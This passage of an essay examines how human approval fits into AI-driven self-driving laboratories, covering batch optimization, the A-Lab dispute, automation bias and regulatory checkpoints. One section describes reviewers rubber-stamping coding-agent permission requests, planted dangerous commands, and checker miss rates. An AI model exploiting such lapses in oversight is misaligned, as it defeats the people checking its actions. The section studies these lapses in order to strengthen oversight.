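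### How an algorithm fills a batch

The simplest way to fill a batch is to take the settings with the highest scores. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* warns that this can produce a cluster of similar candidates. In the temperature example from the first section, a batch of three might be 99, 100 and 101 °C, which are nearly identical experiments.

Desautels, Krause and Burdick (2014), in *Parallelizing Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs in Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, avoid this by using the fact that a Gaussian process's uncertainty depends on where the laboratory has measured, not on what it found. The algorithm can therefore calculate how much an experiment will reduce the uncertainty before anyone runs it.

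It picks 100 °C first, with a predicted yield of 66% and an uncertainty of 12 points, for a score of 90. It then recalculates as if the experiment had returned exactly 66%. The predictions stay the same, but the uncertainty at 100 °C falls to perhaps 3 points and the score to 72. The highest score is now about 80, at 80 °C, so that temperature becomes the second experiment in the batch.

The later choices in a batch have to be made without the results of the earlier ones. If 100 °C gives 88%, the chemist would rather have tried 105 °C next than 80 °C. Desautels and colleagues compensate by widening the model's uncertainty margins, and they prove that the bound on the total shortfall is at most e^C times the bound for choosing one experiment at a time. C limits how much the unfinished experiments could reveal about any one setting. The largest factor by which they could shrink the uncertainty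 anywhere is e^C. If the uncertainty could fall from 12 points to 3, the factor is 4 and the guarantee is four times weaker, but if it could fall only from 3 points to 2, the factor is 1.5.

The loss is therefore small when the model's uncertainty about the search space is already fairly low. A laboratory can reach that state by first running experiments where the model is most uncertain. The laboratory can choose these before any results arrive, so a chemist can approve them all at once without losing information. For several common types of model, Desautels and colleagues prove that after such a start the loss stays within a constant factor that does not depend on the batch size. An earlier version, Desautels, Krause and Burdick (2012), states the condition that the batch size may grow only very slowly with the length of the search.

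They also offer a variant that chooses the size of each batch. It stops adding experiments when the unfinished ones would reveal more than a set amount of information, so its batches are small at first, when little is known, and larger later. A chemist could do the same by approving two or three experiments at a time in the first week and twenty at a time in the fourth.

In tests with batches of 5, 10 and 20, the method generally stayed close to an algorithm that received each result before choosing the next experiment. Some tests used real data on vaccine design and spinal cord stimulation. The guarantee doesn't cover these tests, because Desautels and colleagues used much narrower uncertainty margins than their proof requires. They did so because the margins in the proof made the search explore too much.

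### Random draws and a handful of rounds

Thompson sampling is a simpler way to fill a batch. The algorithm draws one plausible yield curve from the surrogate model and selects the setting where that curve peaks. For a batch of eight it draws eight curves, which usually peak in different places where the model is unsure. Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2017), in *Asynchronous Parallel Bayesian Optimisation via Thompson Sampling*, prove that after a suitable starting set, n experiments spread over several machines are as good as n experiments in sequence, up to an unspecified constant factor. The rise from 40 experiments to 64 in the example, a factor of 1.6, is therefore consistent with the theorem.

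Larger batches still bring diminishing returns. Contal, Buffoni and colleagues (2013) prove in *Parallel Gaussian Process Optimization with Upper Confidence Bound and Pure Exploration* that, if each round takes the same resources whatever its batch size, batches of K shrink the bound on the shortfall by a factor of about the square root of K. Quadrupling the batch therefore only halves the bound.

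Other theorems concern how many rounds a search needs, and so how many approvals a person would have to give. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) studies choosing among a fixed set of options with unknown average payoffs. It proves that a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of trials is enough to match one-at-a-time learning, again up to a constant factor. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 7, so 1,000 trials might need a few dozen rounds at most if the constant is modest. *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Few Batches* (2021) reduces the number of rounds further, to the logarithm of the logarithm, with a first batch of about 32 experiments out of 1,000. These results describe very long searches, and in a 50-run campaign the constants could matter more than the logarithms.

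### What tests of batch size have found

In *Search Strategies for Self-driving Laboratories with Pending Experiments*, Wen, Zeitler and Rupnow (2023) used a simulated laboratory to measure how much pending results slow a search. They fitted a model to 177 real experiments on conductive coatings, let algorithms search it for 100 runs, and kept up to seven results pending at any time. The more results were pending, the more runs the search needed to find the best coating. On standard test functions, adding variables to the search hurt performance more than adding pending results. They advise running expensive experiments one at a time and cheap ones in parallel.

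Batching seems to harm longer searches less. In a molecular design test with 1,000 computer-scored evaluations, *TRACE* (2026) found similar final results for batches of 5, 10, 25 and 40, although five repeats per method were too few to reveal small differences. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) had a language model run data analyses on medical datasets. In about eight hours, it completed 500 analyses in batches of five, compared with 100 when it ran them one at a time, and batching did not reduce the number of distinct surprising findings.

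Parallel workers can also duplicate each other's work. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three AI laboratories working in parallel wrote 120 papers and raised their accuracy on a task to 79.8%, while a single laboratory reached 78.2% with 40 papers. The parallel laboratories reached each milestone sooner, but their final accuracy was just 1.6 points higher with three times as many papers, partly because they sometimes tested similar ideas.

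Physical laboratories already routinely run batches of useful size. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* describes campaigns that ran 48 battery electrolytes or 24 alloys at a time. A person can also supply the variety that a batch needs. *Citrine Informatics* (2026), a software company's account of its own platform, describes a system that ranks the candidates and lets the user pick the batch. The company argues that with only tens of measurements the model has too little data to spread a batch well, while a chemist can draw on knowledge that isn't in the data. This fits the theory, in which batches lose most at the start, but the company is using the argument to justify its own design.

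Batches waste machine time when experiments differ in length, because the next batch can't start until the slowest experiment finishes. Kandasamy and colleagues tuned an image classifier on four processors for two hours, with training runs that took roughly 4 to 16 minutes each. Thompson sampling in batches completed 56 to 68 runs. When each processor started a new run as soon as it was free, the method completed 80 to 88 and found a better classifier. Starting experiments this way would again require a person to approve each one separately, unless she had approved a list in advance.

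### What a campaign approval has to state

When a chemist approves a whole campaign, the loop stops for her only when the system requests a decision. Each request adds one decision latency to the search time, as each expert answer did in the previous section. If the 40 single experiments ran under one approval with three requests, the search would take 442 hours, compared with 400 hours with no requests. Running batches of eight under the same approval would take 122 hours.

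Since one approval replaces 40 decisions, it has to settle in advance what she would otherwise have decided along the way. *Optimal Resource Utilization for Autonomous Laboratory Orchestrators* (2026) notes that researchers typically bound a campaign by time, number of experiments or amount of consumables. These limits set the budget, but an approval also needs a search space, a stopping rule and the conditions for calling a person. The chemist in the section on supervision by exception wrote down all of these except a stopping rule, so her system would have used all 50 runs even if it had found an excellent yield on the tenth.

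A stopping rule is easy to get wrong. Suppose she tells the system to stop at the first yield above 90%, single measurements vary with a standard deviation of three points, and the best settings truly give 87%. Each run at those settings has a 16% chance of reading above 90%, so the campaign has an 82% chance of stopping on a lucky reading within ten such runs. The earlier rule of rerunning every new best result would catch most of these errors.

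Stopping when results no longer improve is also risky, because a different model or range of settings might restore progress. At that point it is better for the system to call the chemist than to end the campaign. Her approval would also need to state whether the system may change its model or range of settings without consulting her.

### The Argonne advisor

Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago built software to detect such plateaus. In *Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery*, Dai, Chan and colleagues (2025) used it with Polybot, a self-driving laboratory that coats surfaces with an ion- and electron-conducting polymer, builds transistors from the films and tests them. They aimed to maximize a figure of merit, the product of how easily charge moves through the film and how much charge the film can store.

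The search space had 4,320 possible combinations of coating speed, temperature, polymer concentration and the width of tiny grooves in the surface. Polybot started with 21 of them, spread across the space. Bayesian optimization with a Gaussian process then improved the films over 12 trials, after which the results began to decline.

The software, which the team calls an AI advisor, tracks the trend after every result, compares several prediction models on the data, and estimates which settings matter most. It detected the decline and rated a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, above the Gaussian process. The scientists switched models and refined the search space. Within about 20 more trials, Polybot made its best film, with a value of 1,275 in the team's units. The whole campaign took 64 trials.

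Dai and colleagues report a 150% gain over films of the same polymer made by spin-coating, a common method in which a spinning surface spreads the solution. The paper also gives two comparisons within the campaign. The baseline values below are calculated from its percentages.

| Best film compared with | Baseline value, approximate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Spin-coated film | 510 | 150% |
| Best of the 21 starting films | 850 | 50% |
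| Best film before the change of strategy | 980 | 30% |

The best of the starting films was already about two-thirds better than the spin-coated one, before any algorithm had learned anything. Much of the 150% improvement therefore came from the coating method and the ranges that people chose beforehand. The change of strategy accounts for at most the last 30%.

The team also let the Gaussian process continue for comparison, and its results kept declining, which suggests that the new model helped. But this was one campaign with one polymer. The software had already identified the better model, so a rule that switched automatically might have done as well as the scientists, though Dai and colleagues did not test that.

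Scientists may respond to the advisor or ignore it, so the loop does not have to stop for an answer. In Dailing's *"AI advisor" helps self-driving labs share control*, Henry Chan, one of the researchers, says that information flows mostly from the software to the people. The team wants later versions to learn from the scientists' decisions.

### GPT-5 and Ginkgo Bioworks

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran a much larger campaign with very large batches. They connected GPT-5, released in August 2025, to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston and had it look for cheaper ways to do cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of in living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds over six months in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. Each plate held four copies of each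 of 78 mixtures.

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 designed mixtures with no earlier data |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, analysis software, a rival team's paper, better DNA and cell extract |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Little change in method |
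| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A new way of scoring designs |

The mixtures in the table add up to 28,008, but Smith and colleagues report a total of 29,527 for the same 480 plates. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates for the full project. Whichever count is used, GPT-5 had only five chances to use the results of one round to design the next.

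Software accepted or rejected each design after checking the plate layout, the controls, the number of copies, and whether each reagent was available in an allowed volume. Smith and colleagues generated twice as many designs as they needed because some failed these checks. A person spending one minute on each of the 29,527 mixtures would have needed 492 hours, or about 12 working weeks.

People made decisions at other points. Ginkgo's Reshma Shetty told Research & Development World that people had chosen the problem. Ginkgo staff wrote the robot protocols, prepared and loaded the reagents, and reformulated some stock solutions after GPT-5's notes recorded large differences between copies of the same mixture. When GPT-5 proposed new reagents, staff asked it to rank them and bought those they could find. They also retested the most promising mixtures by hand in small tubes.

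These human choices affected the main result. The best mixture made a test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 another team had reported. By the paper's figures, the cost per litre of mixture fell by about $390, and more than four-fifths of that saving came from using less cell extract and DNA. Ginkgo's protocol set both amounts, which were the same in every well. GPT-5 then found mixtures that yielded more protein with less of these ingredients, although staff had also improved the extract. The changes before round 3 were all made at once, so their separate effects are unknown.

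Two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws, which people discovered only after running them. In one, GPT-5 had changed a fixed buffer volume to make room for other reagents, and the team added a check to prevent a repeat. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose. At ten minutes a plate, reviewing all 480 in advance would have taken 80 hours to save two. A check that every well contains the essential ingredients would have caught the second flaw with almost no effort. Such flaws had minor consequences here because the reactions were small and the protein was harmless.

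The record doesn't show how much time approval would have added. The reactions usually incubated for 20 hours, but the rounds averaged a month each. Making and running up to 146 plates, buying reagents and improving the extract all took time, and Smith and colleagues don't report how much of the six months went to each.

### Adaptive clinical trials

Medicine has long experience of approving a rule instead of each decision made under it. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2019 guidance defines an adaptive clinical trial as one whose design allows preplanned changes based on results as they arrive, such as dropping a dose that isn't working or assigning more patients to the better treatment. Regulators and ethics committees review the plan before the trial starts, and researchers can then make those changes without asking permission each time.

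I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial that began in 2010, shows what such a plan contains. It tests several drugs at once and favours those that are working best for a patient's type of tumour. A drug leaves the trial as a success when its estimated chance of succeeding in a later 300-patient trial reaches 85%, and as a failure if that chance falls below 10%. No drug gets more than about 120 patients. A laboratory campaign also needs a set of options, a rule for choosing among them, a budget and a rule for stopping.

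Trial statisticians also have a way to guard against lucky readings. A test at the usual 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty if researchers analyze the data once. If they analyze the data five times as it accumulates and stop at the first significant result, the risk rises to about 14%. One standard remedy, devised by Stuart Pocock, sets the threshold at about 1.6% for each of the five analyses, which keeps the overall risk at 5%. Researchers have to fix the number of analyses, or a formula for adjusting the threshold, in advance, because adding an extra analysis when the data seem promising raises the risk again.

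Rules can't cover every situation, so many trials also have a data monitoring committee of independent doctors and statisticians. The committee can compare the treatment groups while the staff running the trial don't know which patients are receiving which treatment. It can recommend stopping the trial because of harm, clear benefit or little hope of success, including for reasons not in the plan. The sponsor usually makes the final decision.

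A trial chooses among a few treatments, while a laboratory campaign may have thousands of possible combinations, some of which nobody has considered. A chemist reviewing her own campaign also lacks the committee's independence. But laboratories could still borrow the practice of simulating a plan before approving it. Trial designers simulate thousands of trials to find out how often their rules would mislead them, and a chemist could similarly test her stopping rule on data from old campaigns.

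Laboratories could also time their reviews as trials do. Trials often continue to enrol patients while the committee examines the data, so a scheduled review delays them little. If the chemist examined the results after every ten experiments while the robot carried on, her reviews would add nothing to the 400 hours unless she stopped or changed the campaign.

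## Whether human review stays careful when proposals multiply

If a laboratory's software proposes 1,000 experiments a day and a reviewer spends six hours a day on approvals, she has about 22 seconds for each. That is enough time to check that the temperature is in range and the reagents are in stock, which software does better, but not to look up whether somebody has already made the compound. Approvals this quick add little delay, but they may not catch any problems.

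### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers estimate the number of machines one person can supervise with a formula called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a person can leave a machine alone before its performance drops too far, and interaction time is how long the person must then attend to it. If a robot can drive alone for nine minutes and then needs a minute of steering, one person can run ten robots, steering each in turn while the other nine drive.

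Real operators run into limits that the formula leaves out. *Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, described how to measure the number of robots one person can control at once. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in Olsen and Wood's tests with simulated search robots, the gains from adding robots tapered off after about eight. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator commanded eight to twelve robots.

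In a laboratory where a person approves every experiment, the neglect time equals the execution time, because the machine stops when its run ends. The table applies the formula to three kinds of experiment from earlier sections.

| Experiment | Execution time | Fan-out, 10-minute reviews | Fan-out, 22-second reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated molecules | 80 seconds | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| Thin films | 50 minutes | 6 | 137 |
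| Yeast cultures | 20 hours | 121 | 3,274 |

The figure of 121 assumes that the reviewer works just over 20 hours a day, since each review takes ten minutes. In six hours she can do 36 reviews, enough to keep about 36 yeast machines going if each starts one run a day. The last column misuses interaction time, which is supposed to be the time a person needs to bring the machine back up to standard. A glance that changes nothing doesn't do that. If a laboratory calculates its fan-out from how quickly reviewers approve proposals, careless reviewing will make it seem to need fewer reviewers.

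### Experts who follow wrong advice

Careful experts also approve bad suggestions, a tendency called automation bias. In a 2023 study led by Thomas Dratsch at University Hospital Cologne, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%.

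Training people to use AI may not be enough to stop them from accepting its mistakes. In a 2025 trial led by Ihsan Qazi, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Those who got sound advice scored 85%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73%.

A chemist reviewing a proposed reaction has no result to look at, and often only the model's argument for running it, whereas a radiologist can form her own opinion from the mammogram. The chemist may also know little about what the system has been doing since she last looked. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes the same problem in people who monitor automated systems. They notice failures later and need time to understand the situation before they can intervene.

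### Approval rates for coding agents

The largest body of data on hurried approval comes from software. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users for permission before most commands that could change something. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure was 97% by August 2026, and that 62% of users had at some point turned off the requests for some or all commands.

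A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. To test how carefully people review requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study, and replaced the text of one request partway through each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, but let through six that testers had refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

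Anthropic was using these results to justify replacing human approval with its own checker, and the testers had little reason to care, since the code wasn't theirs and nothing could break. A chemist who will stand next to the furnace has better reasons to pay attention than they did. Part of the decline over a session may also reflect that the quickest and least attentive testers were the most likely to reach 50 requests. So the 13.6% is probably too low for a laboratory that runs 20 experiments a day.

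But the conditions that produced it also exist in laboratories. The reviewer sees a long run of mostly sound requests, accepting takes one click, and her work stops until she clicks. She might stay alert with ten minutes between proposals, but with 22 seconds there's little reason to expect her to do better than the testers. Nobody seems to have planted bad proposals in a working laboratory to test this.

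If reviewers rejected 3% of proposals and every rejection were right, approval would speed up a loop of one-hour experiments only if each decision came within two minutes, by the formula in the section on expert choice.

Claude Code users treated larger decisions differently, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presented for a whole task. Some of them had probably changed their minds rather than caught a mistake, but people evidently read the plans. This is another reason, besides the hours saved, to ask for approval of batches and campaigns, as the previous section described.

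### The A-Lab claim

The best-known error in autonomous science got past people who had plenty of time to review it. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. The lab ran about 21 experiments a day, so a person with six hours a day for reviewing could have spent 17 minutes on each.

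People and databases had supplied the targets, compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. For each target, models trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make it. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured how the product scattered X-rays, which gives a pattern of peaks characteristic of the crystal. Machine-learning models identified the compounds from the pattern. The software then checked the identification with automated Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. If the target made up more than half of the product, the software counted a success and stopped working on it. Otherwise it tried another recipe.

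Within days Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, objected to the analysis. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton then went through the results compound by compound. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They examined the 36 products that the team had classed as full successes, including two that people had finished by hand, and found at least one of four errors in 35:

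| Error | Products affected, of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 |
| No evidence that the atoms were arranged in the predicted order | 24 |
| The compound was already in the standard database | 3 |

The most common error was overlooking disorder, in which two metals occupy the same positions in a crystal at random instead of fixed, alternating ones. The database of predictions contained only ordered structures, because disorder is hard to calculate. Many of the targets were therefore ordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew in disordered form. Leeman and colleagues think that about two thirds of the claimed successes were the known disordered compounds.

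One target combined lead, tin, antimony and oxygen. Its predicted X-ray pattern is almost identical to that of a disordered compound first reported in the 1980s, so X-rays alone could hardly have distinguished the two.

Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that the refinement was "very beginner, completely novice human level". Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, had already replied that a person could no doubt do a better refinement, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do alone. He also published more data to support the claim that the lab had made the compounds.

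The January 2026 correction withdrew part of the claim. The paper now counts 36 successes out of 57 targets, though this is not the same set of 36 that the critics examined. X-ray data can't settle another four because known compounds would give similar patterns. The paper describes the targets as "new to the lab", meaning absent from the data used to train the recipe models. Either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target may now count as a success.

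The critics had judged half of the fits they checked to be very poor. The team has since disputed this, refining all the patterns again by hand and reporting that in each of the 36 cases a satisfactory fit requires the target to be present. As *AI for Science in Space* (2026) points out, the correction comes from the same experiments and adds no independent evidence that the system is reliable. The claim that made the paper famous, that a robot had discovered dozens of materials unknown to science, clearly no longer holds.

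### Where the attention should have gone

The recipes were far from perfect, since only 30% of the 353 produced their targets. Some included an ingredient that evaporated before it could react, and others needed more heat or more time. A chemist approving every recipe might have rejected a few of these and saved some furnace time. But the mistakes behind the claimed discoveries came before the experiments, when people chose the targets, and after them, when software and then people judged the products. Suppose that reviewing a target or a recipe takes ten minutes and reviewing a claimed success takes an hour:

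| What an expert reviews | Items | Hours | What she could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets, before the start | 58 | 10 | Compounds already known in disordered form |
| Recipes, before each run | 353 | 59 | Unsafe or hopeless recipes |
| Claimed successes, before publication | 41 | 41 | Poor fits, known compounds taken for new ones |

Ten hours reviewing the target list might have prevented much of the embarrassment, and 59 hours reviewing the recipes almost none. Judging results also affects which experiments run next. A-Lab stopped work on a target once it had counted a success, so each false success ended the search for the real compound.

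Reviewing results also requires the right expertise. A-Lab's team wrote up its results and a leading journal accepted the paper, but the process lacked someone who knew solid-state chemistry well enough to ask whether the compound was a disordered one from the 1980s. A laboratory that moves its reviewer from proposals to results has to pick someone who could plausibly prove the results wrong, and that person may have to come from outside.

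Similar errors have continued, and in two cases reported in 2026 the doubtful step was deciding that something was new. *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (2026) reports that MatterGen, a Microsoft system for designing new materials, proposed compounds that were already in its training data. It warns that such tools often mistake known disordered compounds for new ordered ones. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that 950 Claude agents working for 21 hours had found an uncatalogued repeating pattern around a known enzyme. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that a biologist in Copenhagen then said his team had already discovered it.

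Software may take over some of this judging. *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026) describes building an agent for Rietveld refinement and explains why the task has been hard to automate. The usual fit score can be good when the model is wrong and bad when it is right, so experts look at the plotted pattern before they accept an answer. Until an agent can do that reliably, experts will catch more mistakes in an hour of looking at plots than in an hour of approving recipes.

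### Errors that no single result reveals

Reviewing results one at a time can also miss some errors. In *False-science induction in autonomous scientific discovery*, Liang and Liu (2026) simulated laboratories in which every measurement was correct but some were assigned to the wrong samples, as happens when somebody loads a plate the wrong way round. Each value looks plausible, and so does the whole set, because the errors only swap values between samples.

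In one simulation, a search over existing data chose 250 materials in five rounds, after swaps in the data had made cobalt compounds look better than they were. The misled search picked 41 to 50 cobalt compounds, while random selection would have picked about six. The same number of random swaps had almost no effect, because they gave the model no pattern to learn. A reviewer who approved every proposal would have seen a series of reasonable cobalt compounds, each supported by the data.

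Liang and Liu propose checking whether a batch contains far more of one group of candidates than expected. Cobalt compounds made up 2.25% of the candidates, so a batch of 50 with ten of them contains nearly nine times the expected share. If the ratio exceeds the highest seen in uncorrupted runs, the software holds those proposals back and a person checks the sample labels and plate maps. This blocked all the false cobalt proposals when the researchers told the software which group to watch. In a protein search where the software had to watch every group, it blocked 66.5% of the false choices and also raised false alarms. A good search also concentrates its proposals once it has found a good region, so an alarm is only a reason to check them.

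### Making review worth the time

A laboratory can send the reviewer only the high-stakes proposals, as in supervision by exception. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats this as the general problem of supervising many agents, since one person can't review every decision and must choose which ones to scrutinize.

How well it works depends on the filter. Anthropic's checker for Claude Code has a quick first stage that flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of harmful ones. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first stage flags, which cuts the false alarms to 0.4% but raises the misses to 17%, in a test with only 52 harmful actions. Suppose a laboratory had filters this good and one dangerous proposal among its 1,000 a day:

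| Filter | Proposals flagged per day | Review time for each | Chance that a flagged proposal is dangerous | Dangerous proposals missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 86 | 4 minutes | 1 in 92 | 7% |
| Both stages | 5 | 75 minutes | 1 in 6 | 17% |

The filter that misses more hazards may still protect the laboratory better if a larger share of the proposals it flags are hazardous, because people are bad at finding rare things. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. A reviewer who finds a real hazard every week will read flagged proposals differently from one who hasn't found any in months. But neither the filter nor the reviewer can flag hazards that they haven't been taught to recognize.

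Random audits cover some of that gap. The reviewer picks 20 of the day's 1,000 proposals at random and spends 18 minutes on each. If 1% of proposals are bad, she has an 18% chance of finding one on a given day and a 63% chance over a five-day week. The other 980 run anyway, so the audit measures the error rate but doesn't prevent the errors. An audit of results can do both, because the laboratory can hold back its claims until the audit is over. If two thirds of A-Lab's claimed successes were known compounds, an expert who re-examined three of them at random would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one.

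Requiring a written reason for each approval won't make a reviewer think if she has 22 seconds per proposal, because she will paste the same sentence every time or let a language model write it. It works better to have her commit to a judgment before she sees the advice, for example by predicting the yield. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs of this kind in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People followed wrong AI advice less often with these designs than when they were shown the advice with an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least. A laboratory could manage this for 20 proposals a day, and the predictions would also show whether its reviewer's judgment is better than the model's.

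The most direct way to check whether reviewers stay careful is to plant bad proposals and count how many they reject, as Anthropic did with its testers. Airports do the same when they project images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. Planting also makes bad proposals less rare, which should improve detection, based on Wolfe's result. The software must ensure that a planted proposal can never run. It also takes time to plant enough proposals for a useful estimate of the catch rate. A reviewer who catches three of 20 may have a true catch rate anywhere from 3% to 38%.

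Planted proposals also test only for mistakes that somebody thought of. A-Lab's team could have planted recipes with the wrong temperature or a missing ingredient, and a good reviewer would have caught them all. But the team would not have planted a disordered compound misidentified as a new one, because they didn't yet know they were making that mistake.

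## Approvals required by law and by institutions

A laboratory that drops its own approval step may still need permission from someone outside the research team. Materials scientists rarely need it, since powder syntheses and dye reactions do not go before an ethics committee. Testing drugs on established cell lines does not normally count as research on people. Legal and institutional rules apply when an experiment involves people, live animals or organisms that could spread disease, and when a company wants to use the results to get a drug approved.

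### Who approves what

The table lists the main checkpoints. NIH is the National Institutes of Health, the largest US funder of biomedical research, and the FDA is the Food and Drug Administration, the US drug regulator.

| Checkpoint | Trigger | Who approves | What one approval covers | Time limit in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ethics committee (institutional review board) | Research on people | A committee of at least five, including a non-scientist and an outsider, or one experienced member if the risk is low | The protocol and consent form | None |
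| US animal-care committee | Federally funded research on live vertebrates | A committee including a vet and an outsider, or a member it designates | A protocol, for up to three years | None |
| UK project licence | Procedures that may cause an animal pain, distress or lasting harm | The Home Office, after a local ethical review | A programme of work, for up to five years | 40 working days, plus 15 in complex cases |
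| US biosafety committee | Recombinant DNA work at an NIH-funded institution | A committee including at least two outsiders | A registered project | None |
| FDA review before a first human trial | A drug not yet approved for sale | Nobody has to sign, but the FDA can object | The application, including the first trial protocol | 30 days |
| Study director under good laboratory practice | A safety study meant for a regulator | The study director, with the sponsor's agreement | One study plan | None |
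| Quality-unit release | Sale of a drug | The manufacturer's quality unit (in the EU, a "qualified person") | One batch | None |

Under NIH's biosafety guidelines, the approval an experiment needs depends on its risk. Researchers must wait for approval from their institution's biosafety committee before starting riskier experiments, such as most work that puts recombinant DNA into disease-causing organisms. For some less risky work, they only have to notify the committee when they start. Much routine cloning in harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* is exempt.

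Before a first human trial, a company must send the FDA an investigational new drug application (IND) with its animal safety data, manufacturing details and trial protocol. The company may start the trial after 30 days without explicit FDA approval, unless the agency imposes a hold. An ethics committee must also approve the trial, and it can do so during the same 30 days.

Good laboratory practice is the set of rules for safety studies that companies submit to regulators. It makes one scientist, the study director, responsible for the whole study. She signs the plan and every later change, giving the reason for each change. The rules don't require an outside body to agree, so she can approve a change in minutes, but software cannot sign for her. The US rules exclude basic exploratory studies, so they don't apply to a self-driving laboratory that is still searching for candidates.

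Batch release is the only checkpoint in the table that covers a single run of a process. The quality unit, which is separate from production, checks the records and test results and can reject any batch. The tests often take longer than the decision. For example, the standard sterility test for an injectable drug needs 14 days of incubation. Manufacturers can still let an algorithm tune their process. Under ICH Q8, an international guideline on drug development, a company can get approval for a "design space", a range of settings shown to give acceptable quality. It can then adjust settings within that range without further permission from the regulator.

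### Protocols and amendments

Every approval in the table except batch release covers a plan, and most plans allow many experiments. An animal protocol might permit one compound at doses from 1 to 30 milligrams per kilogram, in up to 200 mice, with weekly blood samples. An algorithm can choose each dose within that range without further committee approval. The protocol then works like the campaign approvals described earlier, except that people outside the laboratory granted it.

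If the algorithm proposes changing the approved dose to 50 milligrams, or using rats instead of mice, the researchers have to file an amendment and wait. Researchers running adaptive clinical trials avoid this by writing the possible changes into the plan before the committee sees it. But an algorithm that keeps redesigning the study in ways the plan doesn't include will require an amendment each time.

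The wait for approval of an amendment depends mainly on whether it needs the full committee. The *IRB Quarter 2 (Q2) Dashboard* (2025) of the Mount Sinai medical school in New York gives a median of six days for amendments that one reviewer could approve and 40 days for those that went to the full board. *Ten years of Central IRB review* (Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division at an ethics board that oversees a national network of US stroke trials. New protocols with more than minimal risk go to a board meeting, while amendments typically go through the quicker route.

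A company running a US drug trial can change its approved protocol without a second 30-day wait, once it has sent the change to the FDA and the ethics board has approved it. US animal committees can also shorten the wait by approving a policy in advance that lets a vet confirm certain changes, including a new experimental substance or a different number of procedures, without another committee review.

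### How long committees take

Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, full-board reviews of new studies on people took a median of 22 days from submission to decision, and quicker reviews took a median of five. Only nine studies went to the full board, and their reviews took from 1 to 109 days. At Mount Sinai in spring 2025, the corresponding medians were 62 and 37 days.

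Some of this variation has little to do with risk. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* followed one observational study of brain injuries through committees across Europe. The median time to approval was 114 days, with a range of one to 535 days. Because every committee had the same protocol, the differences must come from the committees, the national rules and the people filing the paperwork.

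Researchers cause part of the delay. *Pandemic preparedness and responsiveness of research review committees* measured how long reviews of COVID-19 studies took in Kenya. The national committee aimed to give its first comments within 14 days but took a median of 24 days when reviewing amendments. The researchers took a median of 18 days to reply. A language model could help them draft replies sooner, but it could not make a committee meet more often.

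Published review times for animal and biosafety committees are harder to find, but their workload suggests that reviews would slow if algorithms led laboratories to file many more amendments. *Improvement plans on the operation of the Institutional Animal Care and Use* reports that the animal committee at Seoul National University handled about 1,000 protocols a year with 24 reviewers. If ten laboratories there each filed 50 amendments a year, the committee would have 50% more documents to read, and even laboratories that never used AI would wait longer.

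### A six-week animal study

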